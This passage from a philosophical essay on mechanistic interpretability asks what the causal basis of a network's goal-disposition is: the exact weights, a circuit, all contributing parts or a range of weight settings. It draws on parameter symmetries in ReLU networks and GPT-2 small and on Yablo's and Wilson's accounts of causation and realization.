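| Incoming weight | 3 | 6 |
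| Outgoing weight | 4 | 2 |
| Contribution for an input of 2 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| Contribution for an input of −2 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 0 × 2 = 0 |

Both weights are different, but the neuron's contribution is the same for every input. The reason is that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$ too, so

$$\frac{w_{\text{out}}}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\, w_{\text{in}}\, x) = w_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{in}}\, x).$$

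*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its input) by $\alpha$, and dividing all its outgoing weights by $\alpha$, leaves the network's function unchanged. Each hidden neuron can have its own $\alpha$. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that a layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for a layer of ten.

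Rescaling doesn't work for every kind of neuron. GPT-2 small's MLPs use a smoother function than ReLU, so doubling and halving their weights in this way would change the output. Its attention heads have a different freedom, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe. A head decides where to attend by using two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and only their product affects the result. For any invertible matrix $g$,

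$$(W_Q\, g^{-1})(W_K\, g^{T})^{T} = W_Q\, W_K^{T}.$$

In GPT-2 small, $g$ is a 64-by-64 matrix, so 4,096 numbers can vary in each of the 144 heads without changing anything the model does. Wang and colleagues used $W_{QK}$, the product of the query and key weights, to describe the heads that complete the sentence about Mary. Varying these numbers doesn't change that product, so their description stays the same, but each variation counts as a new basis if the basis is the whole weight set.

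### Causes in proportion to their effects

The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to produce it and nothing unnecessary. *Proportionality* (2021) explains the idea with his best-known example, a pigeon named Sophie that has learned to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo holds that the target's being red, not its being scarlet, caused the peck, since Sophie would have pecked at any shade of red.

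Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* gives a test for whether a cause is specified at the right level of detail. One cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have occurred when the first was present without the second. For example, red screens off scarlet if any other shade of red would have had the same effect. To pass the test, a cause must screen off every more specific version of itself, and no less specific version may screen it off. The whole weight set fails because two less specific causes screen it off. One is "having these weights or equivalent ones", since an equivalent network would have given the same answer. The other specifies the same weights but leaves out the idle ones.

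How much this matters depends on what proportionality is required for. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, some philosophers treat it as a condition on being a cause at all, while others treat it as a condition only on being a good explanation or a sensible thing to say. If it is a condition on causes, the exact weights are not causally operative and can't be a basis. But that condition looks too strict, since it seems true that drinking hemlock killed Socrates even though another poison would have done the same. The exact weights are probably better seen as a true cause described in needless detail.

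But proportionality does not favor the circuit, because it compares more and less specific versions of the same cause, whereas a circuit and its complement are different parts working at the same time. The survey discusses a similar problem with the pigeon, which pecks only if it isn't wearing a blindfold. By Yablo's test, "a red target and no blindfold" seems to be a better candidate for the cause than "a red target". One response is to use proportionality only to choose the level of detail, and not to separate causes from background conditions. The result is Mill's whole cause, described no more exactly than the effect requires. In a network, this would include the contributing parts of the complement but not their exact numerical values.

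Yablo also warns against requiring a cause to outperform every other candidate, rather than only more and less specific versions of itself. He calculates that if each candidate has a 50% chance of screening off any other, the chance that none survives is 56% with two candidates and 82% with three. An MLP that contributes is still a cause even if another part of the network also does well on the test.

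### What the weights need in order to work

Even the whole weight set is insufficient if it is only a list of numbers, because the architecture determines which values each weight multiplies. The architecture is like the arrangement of atoms in a glass, so it is part of the object that has the disposition. People who call the weights sufficient normally mean the weights as arranged by the architecture.

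The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each a number, is a less obvious case. If GPT-2 small's tokenizer numbered the tokens in a different order, the same weights would produce nonsense. Whether this makes the tokenizer part of the basis depends on how we describe the stimulus. If the stimulus is a written sentence, the tokenizer is part of the object, because something in the object has to convert the sentence into numbers. The tokenizer belongs to the circumstances if the stimulus is a sequence of token numbers, since the conversion has already happened.

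The basis may also have to include the rule that chooses an output, depending on how the manifestation is defined. The weights only give each token a score. If the manifestation is that "Mary" gets the highest score, no such rule is needed, but if it is that the model prints "Mary", either the object has to include a rule for choosing tokens or the stimulus has to specify one. With the same weights, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token has a different disposition to print than one that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

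### Core and total realization

A distinction from the philosophy of mind suggests how much of the network to include in the basis. A state realizes a property if being in that state is a way of having the property. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson took fragility to be the property of having some causal basis or other. On their view, a glass's microstructure realizes its fragility, and asking what fully realizes a disposition is much the same as asking what its basis includes. D. M. Armstrong identified fragility with the microstructure itself, and Lewis remained neutral.

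In *Two Views of Realization*, Wilson (2001) takes up Sydney Shoemaker's distinction between core and total realizations. Wilson defines a core realization of a property as a state of the part of a system most readily identified as playing a crucial causal role. A total realization is a state of the whole relevant system that includes the core and suffices for the property. The standard example of a state that realizes pain is the stimulation of C-fibers, which are thin nerve fibers. This stimulation is a core realization because it plays its role in pain only when other parts of the nervous system respond to it.

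Wilson's other example is a blood pressure of 120/80. The core realization might be a strong heart and clogged arteries, since these most obviously determine the pressure. But they guarantee that reading only in combination with the rest of the circulatory system, including the capillaries, veins and blood. The total realization is the state of that whole system. It excludes the person's brown hair, which has nothing to do with circulation, and the oxygen in the air, which is a background condition that keeps the system working and not a state of the system.

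A total realization in Wilson's sense is thus smaller than the individual. Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, understands Shoemaker's original version more broadly, as including the state of the person's entire mind. In a network, that would be close to the whole weight set, while Wilson's version suggests something between the circuit and the network. For the sentence about Mary, the 26 heads would be the core. The total realization would add the embeddings, the contributing MLPs and whatever else helps produce the answer, and leave out weights that matter only for other kinds of text.

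Wilson also distinguishes background conditions from parts of the system by what we expect researchers to explain. We expect physiologists to refine our account of the parts of the circulatory system, but not to tell us much about its background conditions. By this standard, the electricity that powers a computer is a background condition. The architecture is part of the system, and the tokenizer probably is too, because a researcher explaining how GPT-2 small handles written sentences would describe how text becomes tokens.

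### Whether networks contain such systems

This solution requires a relevant system with its own boundary. Wilson thinks we discover such boundaries rather than choose them, and that cases with two equally good candidates are rare. That is plausible for digestion, but less so for a transformer, in which every component writes to the same residual stream and many serve several behaviors.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and real mechanisms exist at more than one of these levels. The most useful level for studying a network depends on whether the researcher wants to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception.

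The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Researchers can choose whether to describe a network in terms of heads, neurons or weights without choosing which of them contribute to an answer. Similarly, a heart is both a pump and a collection of cells, but toenail length doesn't affect blood pressure under either description. Shared parts aren't a decisive problem either. One MLP can belong to the total realizations of many dispositions, just as blood belongs to more than one system because it carries immune cells as well as oxygen. But the overlap makes each total realization larger and harder to separate from the others.

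Some systems extend beyond the individual. An organism's fitness depends on its environment, so two physically identical organisms can differ in fitness. Wilson calls the total realization of such a property wide. In the grid experiment, the goal square came from the prompt, so the total realization of "heading for this particular square" would include the prompt and therefore be wide. Lewis requires a disposition's basis to be intrinsic, so he would count only the general disposition to follow the prompt as the network's own.

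### The view that the core is the goal

Pober defends a rival view, on which a mental state is the core realizer rather than the total realizer. Pober identifies a digital display with the parts that light up pixels, which LCD and cathode-ray screens both contain even though their mechanisms differ. Similarly, a belief can affect behavior only with the help of systems that process perception and plan movement, but Pober doesn't count those systems as part of the belief because they also serve other functions.

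This gives a defender of the circuit a principled way to set its boundary, by removing whatever also serves other behaviors. Pober's criterion doesn't depend on what an observer knows and is asking about, as Wilson's core partly does. It also distinguishes goals that would share the same basis if the basis were the whole weight set. In the maze network, weights that only detect cheese would belong to the core of the cheese-seeking goal, while weights for finding a route would belong to neither goal's core.

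However, Pober does not claim that the core is sufficient. The fusiform face gyrus, a brain region that helps people recognize faces, would produce no recognition outside a working brain, even with the right electrical currents running through it. The core-realizer view is about what the mental state is, and it allows the behavior's causal basis to be larger. The criterion can also remove too much. The circuit for the sentence about Mary contains induction heads, which also continue repeated sequences, so they wouldn't be part of the core. If every component in a network served several behaviors, nothing would be left in the core.

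Wilson argues against shrinking a realization by moving everything else into its context. If the context can be as rich as we like, the firing of a single neuron could realize pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green. The same argument applies to treating the rest of the network as background to a circuit. If 118 heads and all the MLPs can count as background, so can 25 of the circuit's 26 heads, and then the remaining head could be the basis of the answer "Mary". In a different context, that head could be the basis of something else. Wilson concludes that realization depends on context in any case. A core needs its system, a system needs background conditions, and some systems extend into the world.

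### All the contributing parts

The set of all weights that contribute to the disposition is one candidate between the circuit and the whole network. It satisfies Lewis's completeness requirement because it leaves out only weights that contribute nothing. To identify this set, researchers would have to change weights and check whether the behavior changes in each situation the disposition covers. Changing one weight at a time isn't enough, because backup components can hide a weight's contribution. Testing combinations would reveal more, but each additional weight doubles the number of combinations.

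The result also depends on what counts as a change in behavior. Nearly every weight may affect the scores slightly, so if any change in the scores counts, the contributing parts could include almost the entire network. If only a change in the chosen token counts, small changes in the scores usually make no difference, and a thousand weights might each seem unnecessary even though the network depends on most of them.

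Mackie's example of a sledgehammer that flattens a chestnut shows that a part can contribute to an effect even if the effect would have happened without it. Half of the hammer would have been enough, so neither half was necessary, but both were part of the blow. A test for which weights contribute therefore has to measure what each weight adds when the network is running normally, as well as what happens when that weight is removed.

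### The range that preserves the disposition

A list of contributing weights can still be too specific if it gives their exact values. The other candidate is the range of weight settings that preserve the disposition. Take the earlier example in which a circuit adds $c = 4$ to the lead of "Mary" over "John" and the complement adds $w \cdot s$, with $w = 0.5$ and $s$ between −1 and 1. The answer is "Mary" on every prompt exactly when

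$$c > |w|.$$

This condition includes the complement, which the circuit alone leaves out, but it doesn't specify an exact value. When $c$ is 4, even a $w$ of 3.9 would preserve the disposition. Every network of this form that meets the condition has the disposition.

No one could write such a simple condition for a full language model, but researchers can explore the range around its trained weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines a neighborhood as all the points that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line along which a chosen measure stays below a limit $\epsilon$. One suitable measure is the average difference between the output probabilities of the original and the altered network. For a goal-disposition, the measure could instead be the share of situations in which the network stops acting toward the goal,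 so that damage to unrelated abilities wouldn't count.

A neighborhood of this kind can exclude equivalent networks. In the rescaling example, the weights 3 and 4 gave the same function as 6 and 2, but the midpoint of the straight line between them is 4.5 and 3. For an input of 2, the midpoint weights give 27 instead of 24. If the permitted error on that input were less than 3, the neighborhood would exclude a network that behaves identically.

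Including every weight setting that gives the right behavior causes the opposite problem. "Having weights that produce this goal" only restates the disposition, much as "having something in it that makes it break" restates fragility. Critics of proportionality raise a similar objection. Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. "A red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation" is more general than "a red target", but no one would prefer it as the cause.

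*Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes several proposed remedies, including balancing generality against cohesion. A range could count as cohesive if any two points in it are connected by a path that stays inside it. The neighborhood just defined meets this condition, and so does the set of all rescaled versions of a ReLU network, since each $\alpha$ can change continuously. But swapping two neurons may move the weights to a separate region without changing the function, so a connected range is sometimes still too narrow.

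Listing only the contributing parts removes the idle weights from the whole weight set, and giving a range removes needless precision. The best candidate for a complete basis therefore combines the two, including every contributing part but only in as much detail as the disposition requires. So far, researchers can specify such a basis only for toy networks.

### Prediction, removal and explanation

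If the basis were the exact weight set, a goal that survived a single training step would have a new basis, even if the largest change was in the ninth decimal place. Lewis allows for such swaps. He describes a glass that would lose one basis for fragility when struck, gain another, and break because of the new one. But if every training step were a swap, knowing a goal's basis would never help anyone judge whether the goal had survived. If the basis is a range of weights instead, knowing it does help, because the disposition survives as long as the new weights are still inside the range.

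The exact weights matter for predicting how training will change the network. Suppose a training step raises the contribution of the neuron in the rescaling example, for an input of 2, by adding to each weight 0.01 times the contribution's sensitivity to that weight. The original weights of 3 and 4 become 3.08 and 4.06, and the contribution rises from 24 to about 25.01. The rescaled weights of 6 and 2 produce identical behavior before the step, but they become 6.04 and 2.12, and the contribution rises to about 25.61.

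Training can also move weights along such a family of equivalent settings without improving the network's function, as *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) points out. A network's disposition to change under training is therefore distinct from its goal-disposition, and the basis of that disposition to change includes details that the basis of the goal can omit.

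The whole weight set is the least useful candidate for someone trying to remove a goal, because it doesn't distinguish the goal from the network's other abilities. The list of contributing parts shows where an edit could work, but many of those parts may serve other behaviors. Pober's core is a better target, because deleting only what detects cheese should leave the maze network able to navigate.

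An edit to the core may leave the network close to having the disposition. In the example with $c$ and $w$, suppose someone cuts the circuit's contribution from 4 to 0.4. Since $w$ is 0.5, the network now answers "John", but only on prompts where $s$ is below −0.8. If later training lowers $w$ to 0.3, the network again answers "Mary" on every prompt, although nobody has repaired the circuit. To judge whether a removal will last, a developer needs to know how far the edited network is from the range.

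The best candidate for an explanation depends on the question. The 26 heads explain why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" rather than "John", and adding the exact values of all 124 million weights would obscure this. Hilary Putnam similarly argued that when a square peg won't go into a round hole, the shapes explain more than the position of every particle. The philosopher James Woodward adds a practical reason to prefer such explanations, since nobody ever knows the exact physical configuration. But a network's developers have every weight on file, so this reason doesn't apply, and the case for a shorter explanation has to rest on the details being irrelevant.

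A shorter explanation can also leave out something relevant. The methionine circuit can't explain why the protein model sometimes predicts alanine instead, because the parts that favor alanine lie outside it.
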